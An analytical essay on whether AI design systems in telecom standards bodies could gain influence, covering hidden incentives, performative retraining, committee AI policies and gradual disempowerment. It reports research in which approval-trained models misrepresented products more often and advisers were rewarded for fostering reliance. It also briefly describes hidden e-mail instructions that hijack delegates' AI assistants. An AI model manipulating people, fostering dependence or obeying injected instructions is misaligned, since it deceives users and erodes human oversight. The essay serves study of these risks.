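*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such selection can change what a learning system does. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not.

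One test was a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. The learner's reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the present reward, which favors defecting, and ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which works like the firm's selection among ten versions. Many learners now cooperated, which lowered their present reward but improved their later score, even though the researchers had not changed the rewards.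 This happened more often in larger populations and when selection was more frequent.

Krueger and colleagues also found failures without population-based training. In three of five runs, a learner using Q-learning, a common training method, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time because its past and present choices were correlated. Telling a system to consider only the present task is therefore not a complete safeguard.

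In a standards body, the equivalent of cooperating might be proposing a slightly worse pilot pattern that makes the system's later designs easier to adopt. The search inside each version would not favor such a pattern. But if the firm ranks versions by how many of their designs are adopted over several meetings, it may keep a version that happens to produce such patterns.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner seldom benefited from its earlier choices. This worked well in the simple tests, with some exceptions, but poorly in a simulated news service where recommendations changed readers' interests. A firm could rotate versions of its system among committees. But the method assumes that the copies don't affect one another, while 3GPP's groups share members and often have to change their specifications together.

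### When approval feeds back into training

The firm might instead train its system to predict how much support a design will receive, and then promote the designs with the highest predictions. Promotion can itself increase support, which then enters the next round of training data as evidence that the design is popular. Research on predictions that change what they predict is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, examines what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own use has affected. It calls a model "performatively stable" if it is already the best one for the data that results from its use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

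*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple version that suits the firm's case. The average outcome is s + βh, where s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, h is the model's current prediction, and β is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. In the committee, s could be the support a design earns on its merits. Each retraining replaces h with s + βh. If β is between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − β).

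Suppose pattern X earns 2 points of support on its merits and pattern Y earns 1. Promotion affects Y more because compatible designs attract allies more easily, so β is 0.5 for X and 0.8 for Y. The firm starts with predictions of zero.

| Retraining | Predicted support for X | Predicted support for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Eventually | 4.00 | 5.00 |

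By the eighth retraining, the system ranks Y above X, although X has twice as much merit. The predictions are accurate because Y receives more support by then. The system needs only a record of how much support each design received, with no information about members, votes or alliances.

Hardt is more optimistic about cases where feedback is equally strong for every design. If β were 0.8 for both patterns, the predictions would settle at 10 for X and 5 for Y, and the system would still rank them by merit. Even when β is above 1 and predictions would otherwise grow without limit, developers can make retraining settle by adding a large enough penalty on high predictions. The danger in the committee comes mainly from feedback that favours some designs over others. Several firms could also retrain on the same committee's decisions. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes results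 showing that simultaneous retraining can also settle under suitable conditions.

Whether the retrained system has an institutional model depends on where the firm puts the information. A system that predicts support and uses the prediction to choose designs has an institutional model, even if that model is only two numbers. The ten versions are harder to classify. A surviving version's settings carry traces of the committee's past decisions, but the version has no means of working out what a different committee would accept, so it is more accurate to say that selection has fitted it to the institution than that it models the institution.

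### What leaving out the feedback prevents

The firm could avoid these effects by never letting the committee's decisions influence training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for such a rule. The proposed system uses a fixed set of data to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its developers must not reward it for the effects of its answers or use those effects to choose a later version.

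Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant, Bengio and colleagues would let the system learn about people. It could predict that someone will lie or that a committee will reject a design. They argue that it would not tend to choose its answers for their effects, because training never rewarded it for those effects. Their proof that a dangerous system is unlikely to result relies on assumptions about training and on dangerous systems being rare among all possible ones. The proof also doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an honest system. A delegate could still ask such a system which members will object and use the answer to plan a campaign.

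For the pilot pattern, the rule would require the firm to score designs only in its simulator and to ignore adoptions when choosing between versions. This would keep the system from gradually becoming fitted to 3GPP through its successes and from being rewarded for weak designs that make later adoptions easier.

It would not remove preferences the system had already learned from accepted specifications. It also would not stop the firm's engineers from generating 50 patterns and submitting the one they expect the committee to like. The submitted designs would then suit the committee even though the system had not changed.

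Feedback can also reach the system through technical data. After 3GPP adopts the pattern, new channel measurements come from phones that use it. These measurements may describe the channel best at the points where the pattern places its pilots. If the firm trains the next version of the system on them, that version may favour similar patterns, even though nobody gave it any information about the committee's decision. To avoid this, the firm would have to collect measurements that don't depend on the pattern in use.

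### Tests for an institutional model

A system's stated aim doesn't show whether it has an institutional model, but the firm could run several experiments to find out.

The firm could begin with tasks in which a feature that committees like reduces accuracy and has no technical benefit. For example, if the simulator contained no old phones, backward compatibility would only waste capacity. A system guided by capacity alone should then choose the incompatible pattern X. If it keeps choosing the compatible pattern Y, something other than its stated aim is affecting the result. The cause might still be a habit copied from old specifications, so the firm would need further evidence.

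If the training data include records of which designs the committee accepted, the firm could train a second copy of the system on the same records with the outcomes shuffled. Both copies would be trained on the same designs, but only the first would have the committee's real decisions. If the designs they propose differed consistently, and by more than repeated training runs normally produce, this would show that information about the committee's decisions affects what the system proposes.

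A change in the committee can help distinguish a system that models the committee from one that selection has only fitted to it. The firm could tell the system that the manufacturer with the old phones has withdrawn its objection, while leaving the technical task unchanged. A system that uses information about what members want might switch from Y to X at once, while a fitted system would keep producing the same designs until somebody retrained it. If the system accepts only channel measurements as input, neither the firm nor a user can give it institutional facts like this one.

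Researchers could also examine the system's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a design. They would train a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the committee had accepted each of a set of past designs. The classifier would have to do better than one that used only the designs' technical features, since technically better designs may be accepted more often. The researchers would then remove or alter the information the classifier had used and see whether the system's designs changed. If they didn't, the system may contain the information without using it.

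The firm could look for the behaviour that Krueger and colleagues found by simulating a committee in which a weaker proposal today makes the next one more likely to pass. It should test the whole system, including the method for choosing between versions, because learners that passed the test alone often failed once selection was added. A tool built to predict committee objections will probably fail several of these tests, since it needs a model of the institution to do its job.

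A system can also pass because it is too weak to find the behaviour or has had too little training. Krueger and colleagues made their test environments extremely simple so that a learner affected by the incentive would be likely to act on it. A pass on a complicated committee simulation would be weaker evidence. The firm would also have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the system or gave it new kinds of input.

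## What AI systems do in standards work and what committees allow

The AI systems now used in standards work are mostly general-purpose language models, trained on material about committees as well as radio. People use them to draft proposals, answer e-mails and look for faults in specifications. The models do some of these tasks much better than others, and standards bodies disagree about how much of this work to allow.

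### Finding faults in 3GPP's specifications

3GPP's specifications grew from 59,258 pages in Release 8, the first for 4G, to 195,752 pages in Release 18. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help engineers find and correct security weaknesses in this text. They built the test from 200 security-related change requests, selected from 205,374 that 3GPP had approved, and used the engineers' own changes and reasons as the reference answers.

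In the first of three tasks, a model saw only the old text and had to explain what was wrong with it. In the second, it also saw the reason for the change and had to outline a revision. In the third, it saw the tracked changes and had to work out the reason for them. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers against what the engineers had written. When eight doctoral students marked a sample, they often disagreed with one another, but GPT-4o usually agreed with the majority.

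| Model | Finds the fault, one try | Finds the fault, five tries | Outlines a revision, one try | Explains a revision, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 127.9 | 186.8 | 132.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 29.2 | 176.8 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 18.1 | 126.4 | 27.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B after special training | 27.2 | 57.8 | 160.5 | 106.4 |

The scores are averages out of 200. Most models could outline a revision once they knew the problem, but only those that reason in steps before answering, such as o3-mini, often found the problem themselves. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones generally scored higher, so today's would probably do better.

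The five-try score overstates how useful the models would be, because somebody still has to pick out the right answer. At o3-mini's one-try rate, five answers to each of the 200 questions would give about 445 right answers and 555 wrong ones. The test also included only passages that 3GPP later changed, so every passage had a real fault, and the results can't show how often a model would flag sound ones. Most passages in a live specification are sound. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passages are faulty, and a model flags 9 of those but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. Engineers would then have to check 303 flagged passages to find 9 real faults.

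Dong and colleagues also trained a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on 3GPP's specifications and change requests. Training on the requests as written made it worse at explaining revisions, because engineers usually give their reasons in only a line or two. The researchers therefore had larger models write fuller reasoning leading to the same answers, and training on this text roughly tripled the small model's five-try score for finding faults. Adding a one-sentence hint about the underlying cause raised that score again, from 57.8 to 103.2. GPT-4o wrote the hints from the correct answers, so they simulate help from an expert who already suspects the cause.

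The trained model also identified the weaknesses behind all 30 known mobile network attacks the researchers tested it on, given ten attempts at each, while an earlier automated method had identified 19. But the researchers had picked out the relevant passages by hand, which is much of the work in a specification this large. They concluded that people still need to check the models' proposals, and should still make the decisions even if the models become fully autonomous.

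The training data included only requests that 3GPP had approved, so the model may also have learned the committee's preferences. The general models may have learned some of the same material, since 3GPP publishes its change requests.

### Whether an AI system can originate a design

Correcting a faulty clause is a smaller achievement than inventing the pilot pattern. Chong Feng, who wrote the relevant part of *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), argues that AI systems "cannot originate" because they only recombine and extend what they were trained on, and that no better model will change this. In Feng's view, people have the ideas, and AI helps to express, test and translate them.

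There is good evidence against the claim in its plain sense. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published results from AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. For four-by-four grids, in an arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm the result by writing out the algebra.

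Feng could reply that people chose AlphaTensor's problem and the rules of its search. Feng's better examples of originality are recognising that a framework is wrong or that a field is asking the wrong question, and AlphaTensor did neither. But few contributions to a standard require either. Engineers already want to know how to measure a radio channel with fewer pilot signals, so a system that searches thousands of patterns can find a new and useful answer within the existing framework.

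The pilot pattern has to go through 3GPP, but a new method can also come into use without a committee. DeepMind reported in 2023 that another system, AlphaDev, had found shorter routines for sorting a few numbers, and engineers added them to a widely used library for the programming language C++. ISO's C++ standard specifies the result a sorting function must produce and roughly how fast it must be, but leaves the method to the library's developers.

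### Cheap text and busy readers

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general mailing list about "AI slop" in his working groups. He described badly thought-out e-mails that seemed to come straight from a language model. When somebody pointed out a mistake, the sender replied with a strangely polite message that either admitted the misunderstanding or denied it. Hilliard worried most about the work this created for everyone else, since a model can produce a reply in seconds but an expert needs time to answer it. He expected this to burn people out.

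The thread grew to more than 80 messages. In *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, Moriarty (2026) replied that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments. When she is, an AI-generated assignment usually takes her much longer. By July, Nottingham was describing groups "flooded" with AI-generated drafts and warning that the IETF's openness might be a vulnerability. Writing a draft used to take enough effort to show that its author was serious, but now it may take almost none.

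Suppose a group receives 100 drafts, 10 of them good, and its members have time to read 20. If they choose at random, they will read about two good ones. If AI tools add 200 poor drafts, they will read fewer than one good draft on average. Readers then have more reason to choose by the author's name. Simcoe and Waguespack found that names already had a large effect on individual drafts in the early 2000s. An unknown engineer can now write a proposal more easily but may find it harder to get anyone to read it.

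The same tools help people who struggle with English. Feng, who isn't a native speaker, uses an AI assistant to find relevant messages, reads them and forms a view, then asks the assistant for a draft in English. The draft is often more hedged than Feng wants and may need several rounds of correction. Farrell and Feng began writing together after a mailing-list exchange in which a reader identified AI-generated text and stopped responding.

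As a reader of such messages, Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin is most disturbed by their lack of uncertainty. Their senders seldom ask what somebody meant, perhaps because the tool picks a likely meaning and continues as if it were settled. He argues that a reader who can't tell whether a person stands behind a message may reasonably treat it as spam, though he accepts that this won't work once such messages become common. The two authors still disagree about whether it would be better if readers couldn't tell that a sender had used AI.

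### Tools that know the committee

Nottingham has also built software that gives language models information a restricted radio designer would lack. His tool *ietf-llm* collects the IETF's mailing lists, meeting transcripts, drafts and ballots so that a model can search them. In his sample questions, a user asks which objections a proposal is likely to meet in a particular working group, given the concerns people have raised before, or asks the model to review a meeting and describe any bias by the chairs.

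A companion set of instructions, *ietf-skill*, covers procedure and manners. The instructions state that an e-mail address doesn't show whose position a participant represents, and they discourage reopening settled questions or making a proposal without engaging with work already in progress. A general model with both tools has the written procedure and a searchable record of what members want.

Forecasting objections can improve a design. For example, an engineer who learns early that three operators have complained about battery life can reduce the design's power use. The same forecast could help somebody word a proposal so that the operators overlook the problem. Nottingham calls the tools early work and gives no accuracy figures, so an author might also spend weeks answering an objection nobody would have raised.

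Similar tools may follow in other bodies. *MM-Telco* (2025), a paper on language models for telecommunications, suggests using recordings of 3GPP meetings to write summaries and detect inconsistent or redundant proposals. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Driven Web Standards Specification Community Group* (2025) invited people to develop AI systems that help write web standards. People can join the group without being W3C members.

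Delegates who rely on such tools can also be manipulated through them. Farrell and Feng warn that a participant could hide instructions to AI systems in a version of an e-mail that the list's archive doesn't display. A delegate's AI assistant might then follow a rival's instructions while summarising the discussion.

### From permission to prohibition

ISO and IEC have some of the most detailed rules on AI use. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced version 2.0 of their guidance on 29 June. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells experts not to use AI as a substitute for attending, participating or making decisions. Other permitted uses depend largely on who supplied the AI tool.

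| Use | Tool the expert obtained | Tool a national member licensed | Tool ISO or IEC licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording or transcribing a committee meeting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improving the wording of a draft standard | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means the answer may depend on trials and members' later decisions. The distinction between tools mainly protects copyright and confidential documents, because an ordinary chatbot's owner may keep what users type into it.

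These rules restrict the text of a standard more than the ideas in it. They allow brainstorming, so an expert may ask a personal chatbot for ten possible pilot patterns and then describe the best one in their own words, but may not paste the chatbot's description into the draft.

ESTA, a trade association that writes standards for stage lighting and other entertainment equipment, bans all use of AI in standards development. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids participants to use AI to draft standards, comment on drafts or support a vote. They also may not submit a published ESTA standard to an AI tool "for any purpose whatsoever". The policy defines AI as any machine or process that does what people normally think requires human intelligence. Read literally, this definition might cover a simulator an engineer uses to compare designs.

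*Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), which W3C's Advisory Board endorsed but W3C as a whole did not, lets each participant decide whether to use AI. It recommends AI for building quick demonstrations, testing features and suggesting names. It warns that models are unlikely to help define something that doesn't exist yet, because their training data often lacks the latest discussions. It also warns against long machine-written arguments that other people have to read. Participants remain responsible for what they submit, whatever tools they use.

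Other bodies deal with narrower risks. Bluetooth SIG's *AI guidance policy* permits responsible use but forbids members to upload confidential or unpublished documents to AI services. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Policy On Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023) requires the chair of each technical meeting to remind participants that the Forum's ordinary intellectual property policy covers AI-generated contributions.

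IEEE's general rules for standards work seem to have the same effect. IEEE SA's *Copyright FAQS for Working Group and Activity Chairs* defines a contribution as any material presented in a standards activity, which is broad enough to include a model's output. IEEE automatically receives a licence to use any previously unpublished material submitted to it, according to IEEE SA's (2026) policy slides for the Ethernet working group. But purely machine-written text has no copyright in the United States, so there may be nothing to license. IEEE's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Text* require authors to disclose AI-generated content, but they apply to papers in IEEE publications, not to proposals for standards.

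In September 2026, ETSI's list of governing documents included a code of conduct, drafting rules, and guides on patents and competition law. It included no separate AI policy, though one of the listed documents may contain a rule on AI. In 3GPP, only a member can submit a change request, so an organisation is responsible for each request even if software wrote it.

### Which rules a committee can enforce

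During the IETF's February discussion, Brian Carpenter proposed asking anyone submitting a draft whether they had used AI to produce it and, if so, whether the authors had personally checked the result. John Levine expected people who submit the worst drafts to lie. Some might not understand the question, and others might have an employer who pays a bonus for each document the IETF publishes. In the same thread, Michaelson (2026) asked what should happen if somebody discovered a false answer just before publication. Stopping the document would require carefully defined rules and probably a way to appeal.

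ESTA enforces its own ban by asking anyone it suspects of using AI for an explanation and checking the text for "AI fingerprints", meaning patterns that identify machine-written text. If it finds them, it permanently dismisses the comment or vote, though the person can appeal. But the policy describes compliance as "inherently trust-based", and software that detects AI text makes mistakes. Suppose ESTA checks 1,000 comments, 100 of which came from AI, with software that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 80 machine-written comments and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

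The ban is even harder to enforce against a technical idea than against a written argument. An engineer who rewrites a chatbot's argument may remove every sign of where it came from, but a design has no such signs to begin with. A pilot pattern with a shift of four frequencies is the same whether a person or a program chose the number. ESTA could learn where it came from only if the engineer said so or somebody produced the records.

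Confidentiality rules have a similar weakness, because a committee can't see what its members type into a chatbot at work. ISO and IEC can control the tools they license, which gives them a reason to offer good ones. The IETF has little to keep confidential, since its mailing lists and drafts are already public.

Committees can more easily enforce a rule that makes a person answer for each contribution, because they don't have to find out how the person produced it. They can ask the engineer why the shift is four frequencies instead of six and what happens when the phone is on a fast train. Commenters on Farrell and Feng's draft suggested that the IETF's live meetings and slow progress might already protect it by making heavy reliance on AI easier to notice over time.

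Such questioning tests whether somebody understands the proposal, so an engineer who has studied a machine-generated design can pass. It may also lead a committee to reject a good design because its sponsor can't explain it, even if simulations support it. And it takes up the time of the experts Hilliard was worried about. Several people at the IETF therefore want fewer proposals to reach this stage, and Nottingham has suggested giving less weight to drafts until a group has agreed on what it needs.

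Committees can easily check only part of ISO and IEC's rule on attendance. They can see whether an expert attended the meeting and took part, but not whether the expert had asked a language model how to vote.

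## Whether influence can grow without an institutional model

A delegate who asks a language model how to vote is relying on a tool that has probably read a great deal about committees. The harder case is the system imagined at the start, which has only channel measurements and a simulator and searches for accurate pilot patterns. The argument that such a system could still gain influence has six premises:

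1. A purely technical system can produce designs worth adopting.
2. People carry those designs into committees.
3. The designs that committees adopt bind others.
4. Binding others brings leverage or standing.
5. The leverage or standing is the system's own, or serves its ends.
6. No step needs an institutional model inside the system.

### How well the premises hold

Deciding which designs are worth adopting takes more than engineering data. A pattern that does well in a simulator may be useless if phones already on sale can't read it, and someone must first decide that pilots are worth improving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from language models with papers later published by researchers in the same areas. The models fell well short, mainly because they were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. But the comparison measures how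 closely the models followed human researchers, so it may miss useful ideas that nobody else pursued. A firm can also give the system a problem people have already chosen, with a score anyone can check. The first premise is therefore sound for problems like the pilot pattern but doubtful for open-ended ones.

The second premise doesn't require the system to persuade anyone, because engineers will take a good design to a committee if they expect to gain from it. They may still fail, since merit is often not enough. The maintainers of the programming language Go decide on proposals in public, and *An empirical study on declined proposals* (Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues, 2025) classifies 448 of their refusals by main reason. Poor feasibility accounted for 22.8 per cent, conflict with the project's principles for 11.4 per cent, and lack of consensus for 5.8 per cent. People who know the project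 can fix some of these problems before submitting a proposal. The premise therefore holds, but only because these people have the institutional knowledge that the system lacks.

An adopted design binds nobody if manufacturers ignore the standard, as they did with HIPERLAN. But the third premise requires only that some adopted designs are binding, and a pilot pattern that every base station uses is binding.

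The firm's leverage is less certain. It could not collect royalties under W3C's royalty-free rules, and nobody could validly patent the pattern if no human conceived it. The delegates who presented the work gain the standing. An engineer who merely forwards a machine's output may therefore get the firm's work into the specification and earn the firm a reputation for good proposals, but not secure a valid patent.

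The fifth premise is the weakest. An AI system can't own a patent, join ETSI or chair a group, so the leverage doesn't legally belong to it. The leverage might still serve the system's ends. If the pattern earns $5 million, the firm may spend some of it on more computers for the system, which then finds better patterns. But a score for accuracy per pilot only ranks patterns against each other, and a larger budget or continued use doesn't raise it. Wheat spread because farmers profited from growing it, yet few people would say that wheat wields power over farmers. Anyone who counts the extra computers as a gain for the system has to show that its training favoured outputs that bring such gains.

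The sixth premise seems easy to accept, since the firm's staff can know whatever the system doesn't. One reason to doubt it is that technical files contain a lot of information about committees. *Understanding Telecom Language Through Large Language Models* (2023) describes models trained on 3GPP working-group documents from 2009 to 2019. The model in *MM-Telco* could identify the working group behind a text with 84.9 per cent accuracy. But the groups deal with different subjects, so a model can recognise a group from the topic alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has learned what the group's members want, or that it uses such information to choose designs.

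### Three conclusions

The premises can support three conclusions that are easy to confuse. They differ in who gains, and in whether anyone can direct the result.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gains power | 1 to 4 | The operator holds the rights, votes or offices |
| The system's choices shape what others must do, though nobody steers them | 1 to 3, and 6 | Neither the system nor its operator picks designs for their effect on others |
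| The system gains power it can use | 1 to 5 | The system's later outputs can depend on what it has gained |

A firm with a good design, a valid patent and capable delegates has the same bargaining power whether the design came from an engineer, a restricted system or a general language model, so the operator's gain doesn't depend on what information the system contains.

Influence can grow without anyone steering it, and without patents or committee offices, because phones have to follow the pattern even if its contributor earns nothing. This still depends on the sixth premise, because a system that chose its designs by considering how a committee would react would be partly steering its own influence.

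The third conclusion can be reached without an institutional model only if all six premises hold, and the last two conflict. To exploit its leverage over phone makers, a system would have to choose its outputs using information about how phone makers make decisions, which would mean it had an institutional model. It could use the computers that the royalties paid for without knowing anything about phone makers, but it would not then be using its leverage over them. The only way around the conflict is selection, which might leave the firm with a system that behaves as if it were exploiting its position although nothing inside it represents that position.

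*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proposes a measure of the influence of a system that can only give advice. A person acts on the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The system's power is the furthest its advice could move events from the course they would have taken without it. In a single step, the advice can change the probability of any outcome by at most ε. If the firm submits the system's pattern 30 per cent of the time and its engineers' own pattern otherwise, the limit is 30 percentage points.

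By this measure, even a system that aims only at accuracy has power, because the measure counts every output the system could send, including those its training would never lead it to send. The measure therefore shows how much depends on the system, which matters for the second conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the system can use that dependence for any purpose.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar distinction, drawn by Bales (2024), between domination and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI systems actively exercise power over people. Disenfranchisement means that they play the key role in determining humanity's future, possibly without dominating anyone. Influence that nobody steers is closer to disenfranchisement, though the choice of a pilot pattern has far smaller effects.

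### A sealed designer whose firm files the patents

In the simplest case, the system receives channel measurements, returns a pattern and gets no information about what happens next. The firm's engineers improve the pattern enough to count as its inventors, and the firm patents it and submits it to 3GPP.

The firm gains power if its delegates succeed. The system gains nothing it can use, because it receives no information from the committee or the licence talks. Whether its choices have effects that nobody controls depends on how closely the engineers check its output. Suppose 95 per cent of the measurements come from cities and 5 per cent from the countryside, and the system has found two patterns.

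| Pattern | Errors in cities | Errors in the countryside | Average in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 2.5% |
| B | 3% | 4% | 3.05% |

The system returns pattern A, which has the lower average error rate. If the firm submits it without looking further and 3GPP adopts it, people in the countryside will get three times as many errors as they would with B, though nobody at the firm decided that they should. If a fifth of the measurements had come from the countryside, the averages would have been 4 per cent for A and 3.2 per cent for B, and the system would have returned B.

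The influence in this example comes from an objective and a set of measurements that people chose for other reasons, perhaps because city data were cheaper to collect. A committee could prevent it by testing both patterns on measurements that the firm didn't supply. Rival engineers have good reason to ask for such a test, so this is easy to do if someone has time to run the simulations. Losing the patent would remove the firm's bargaining power but wouldn't help the people in the countryside.

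### The same designer retrained on acceptance records

Suppose the firm trains the system further on which of its past proposals 3GPP accepted. The sixth premise fails if the system then chooses designs by predicting whether 3GPP will accept them, but not if the firm merely keeps the versions of the system whose designs succeed.

A model can learn a good deal about what a community favours from records of that community's reactions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained them to pick the one with more citations. One model's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and it reached 83.1 per cent on papers published after those in the training data. They then used a trained judge to reward another model for proposing ideas the judge preferred. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*,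 Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also trained an idea generator on citations and reported that the estimated impact of its ideas increased.

These models were trained on a wide range of scientific text before the experiments, so their success doesn't show that a system trained only on radio data could do the same. Choosing between two finished papers is also easier than proposing an approach that people will adopt, and *IdeaTaste* found that language models were weakest at proposing such approaches. A retrained designer might be better at ranking patterns the simulator has produced than at inventing one the committee will like.

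The Go study suggests that designs and outcomes may not be enough. Kondo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to predict which proposals the maintainers would decline. They scored its predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the model identified. The model scored 0.88 when it could read the discussion and 0.67 from the proposal alone. The maintainers had declined 448 of the 785 proposals they had decided, so always predicting "declined" would score about 0.73 on that set. If the test had a similar mix, the proposals alone gave the model no useful advantage. Much of the useful information was in the comments, which a firm could easily leave out of a radio designer's training data.

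Training on approval can also reward the wrong thing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small language models on the messages that simulated shoppers, voters and social-media users preferred. They measured five kinds of harmful content in each model, and nine of the ten measures rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One model misrepresented the product in 2.28 per cent of its sales pitches before a version of this training and 2.60 per cent afterwards. That increase is small, and a language model played the audiences during training, but human participants also preferred the retrained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The equivalent for a radio designer would be a pattern that does well in the tests a committee usually requests and badly elsewhere.

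A retrained designer might also change the committee it learns from. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, recommenders trained with an outer selection loop made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further than other recommenders did. For the same level of performance, they also caused larger changes in who used the service. If a committee accepts several patterns of one type, its members build equipment around that type and have reason to accept more.

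Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a system with power it can use, because the success of earlier designs affects later ones. But the system gains only a better fit with one committee. It can't save that advantage for a more important vote or trade it for something else, and the advantage may disappear when the members change. The firm can stop earlier success from affecting later designs by keeping acceptance records out of training and out of the choice between versions.

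### A designer whose standards only it can maintain

The next case begins after several releases. The system's pilot scheme now has thousands of settings that affect one another. No engineer can say what will go wrong if a committee changes one of them, so every proposed correction has to go through the system.

A firm could reach this point without planning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. Fewer people then have those skills, which makes replacement more likely and more necessary. Few young engineers would spend years learning to tune pilot patterns by hand if they expected an AI system to do it better by the time they finished.

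Oberman models a similar process for one person and an adviser. Somebody asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone, although they still want to go to the same places. In the model, reliance grows by a fraction η of whatever independence remains and fades by a fraction δ each round:

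ε (next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Suppose the firm follows the system on 20 per cent of its design decisions, with annual rates of η = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. Reliance rises to 27 per cent after one year and 46 per cent after five, and eventually settles at 67 per cent. This can happen without the system intending it, as long as the system is right often enough for people to stop checking.

Oberman's main result concerns an adviser that is rewarded whenever the person approves and chooses its messages to maximise its total reward. Encouraging reliance reduces the adviser's reward at first but increases it later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A designer scored only on accuracy lacks this incentive because it gets no reward for approval. It could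 acquire the incentive if the firm began to reward it for the satisfaction of the firm's engineers over several years.

The firm that operates the system has a very strong position in this case. Other companies have to come to it for every correction, and it can charge for the service even after its patents expire. But the firm also depends on the system. Its staff can't do the work themselves, so they may protect the system's budget and resist replacing it. The system benefits from this in roughly the way wheat benefits from farmers. Without an institutional model, the system can't threaten to withhold a correction or offer one in return for something, so people's dependence on it gives it no bargaining power.

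Dependence also has to be hard to reverse before it amounts to a lasting loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control isn't enough. By a similar test, a committee that could train 20 engineers in two years to maintain the scheme would not have lost control permanently, though the training would be expensive.

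To limit the system's influence, a committee could refuse any revision that a second team, working without the system, can't reproduce and explain. This would also exclude some good designs that nobody can explain yet. Oberman considers two other safeguards. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, and clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to encourage reliance. Neither restores value the person has already lost. Similarly, if the firm limited its use of the system tomorrow, the phones already on sale would still need the old scheme.

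### Rival firms that use one model

In the last case, five competing companies license the same design model. They give it similar measurements and submit almost identical pilot patterns without consulting one another.

Delegates could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. Suppose each of five engineering teams has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same model, which has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw, and nobody checks separately, all five will miss it in 20 per cent of cases.

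3GPP's limit of 16 votes per corporate group doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each group separately even when several get their advice from the same source. Five unrelated groups could have 80 votes, or 73 per cent of a ballot of 110, which is enough to pass the pattern. No company has broken a rule, and the model has no information about voting.

The companies themselves may gain little. If their copies of the model all produce the same design, one company will usually have filed its patent application first, and the others may have to pay royalties on it. The model's supplier has more to gain. It could change the training so that the model favours techniques the supplier has patented, and its customers might not notice. The supplier would then be directing the model's influence and gaining power from it.

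If nobody does this, the case is the clearest example of influence that nobody directs. Each company chose the model for its own reasons, and none of them planned for their proposals to agree. Yet matching designs aren't always a sign of shared error, because independent teams should also find the pattern if it really is the best. The committee could test whether the model caused the agreement by asking a team that doesn't use it to solve the same problem, or by running the model on different measurements. If the pattern stays the same when the measurements change greatly, the agreement probably comes from the model.

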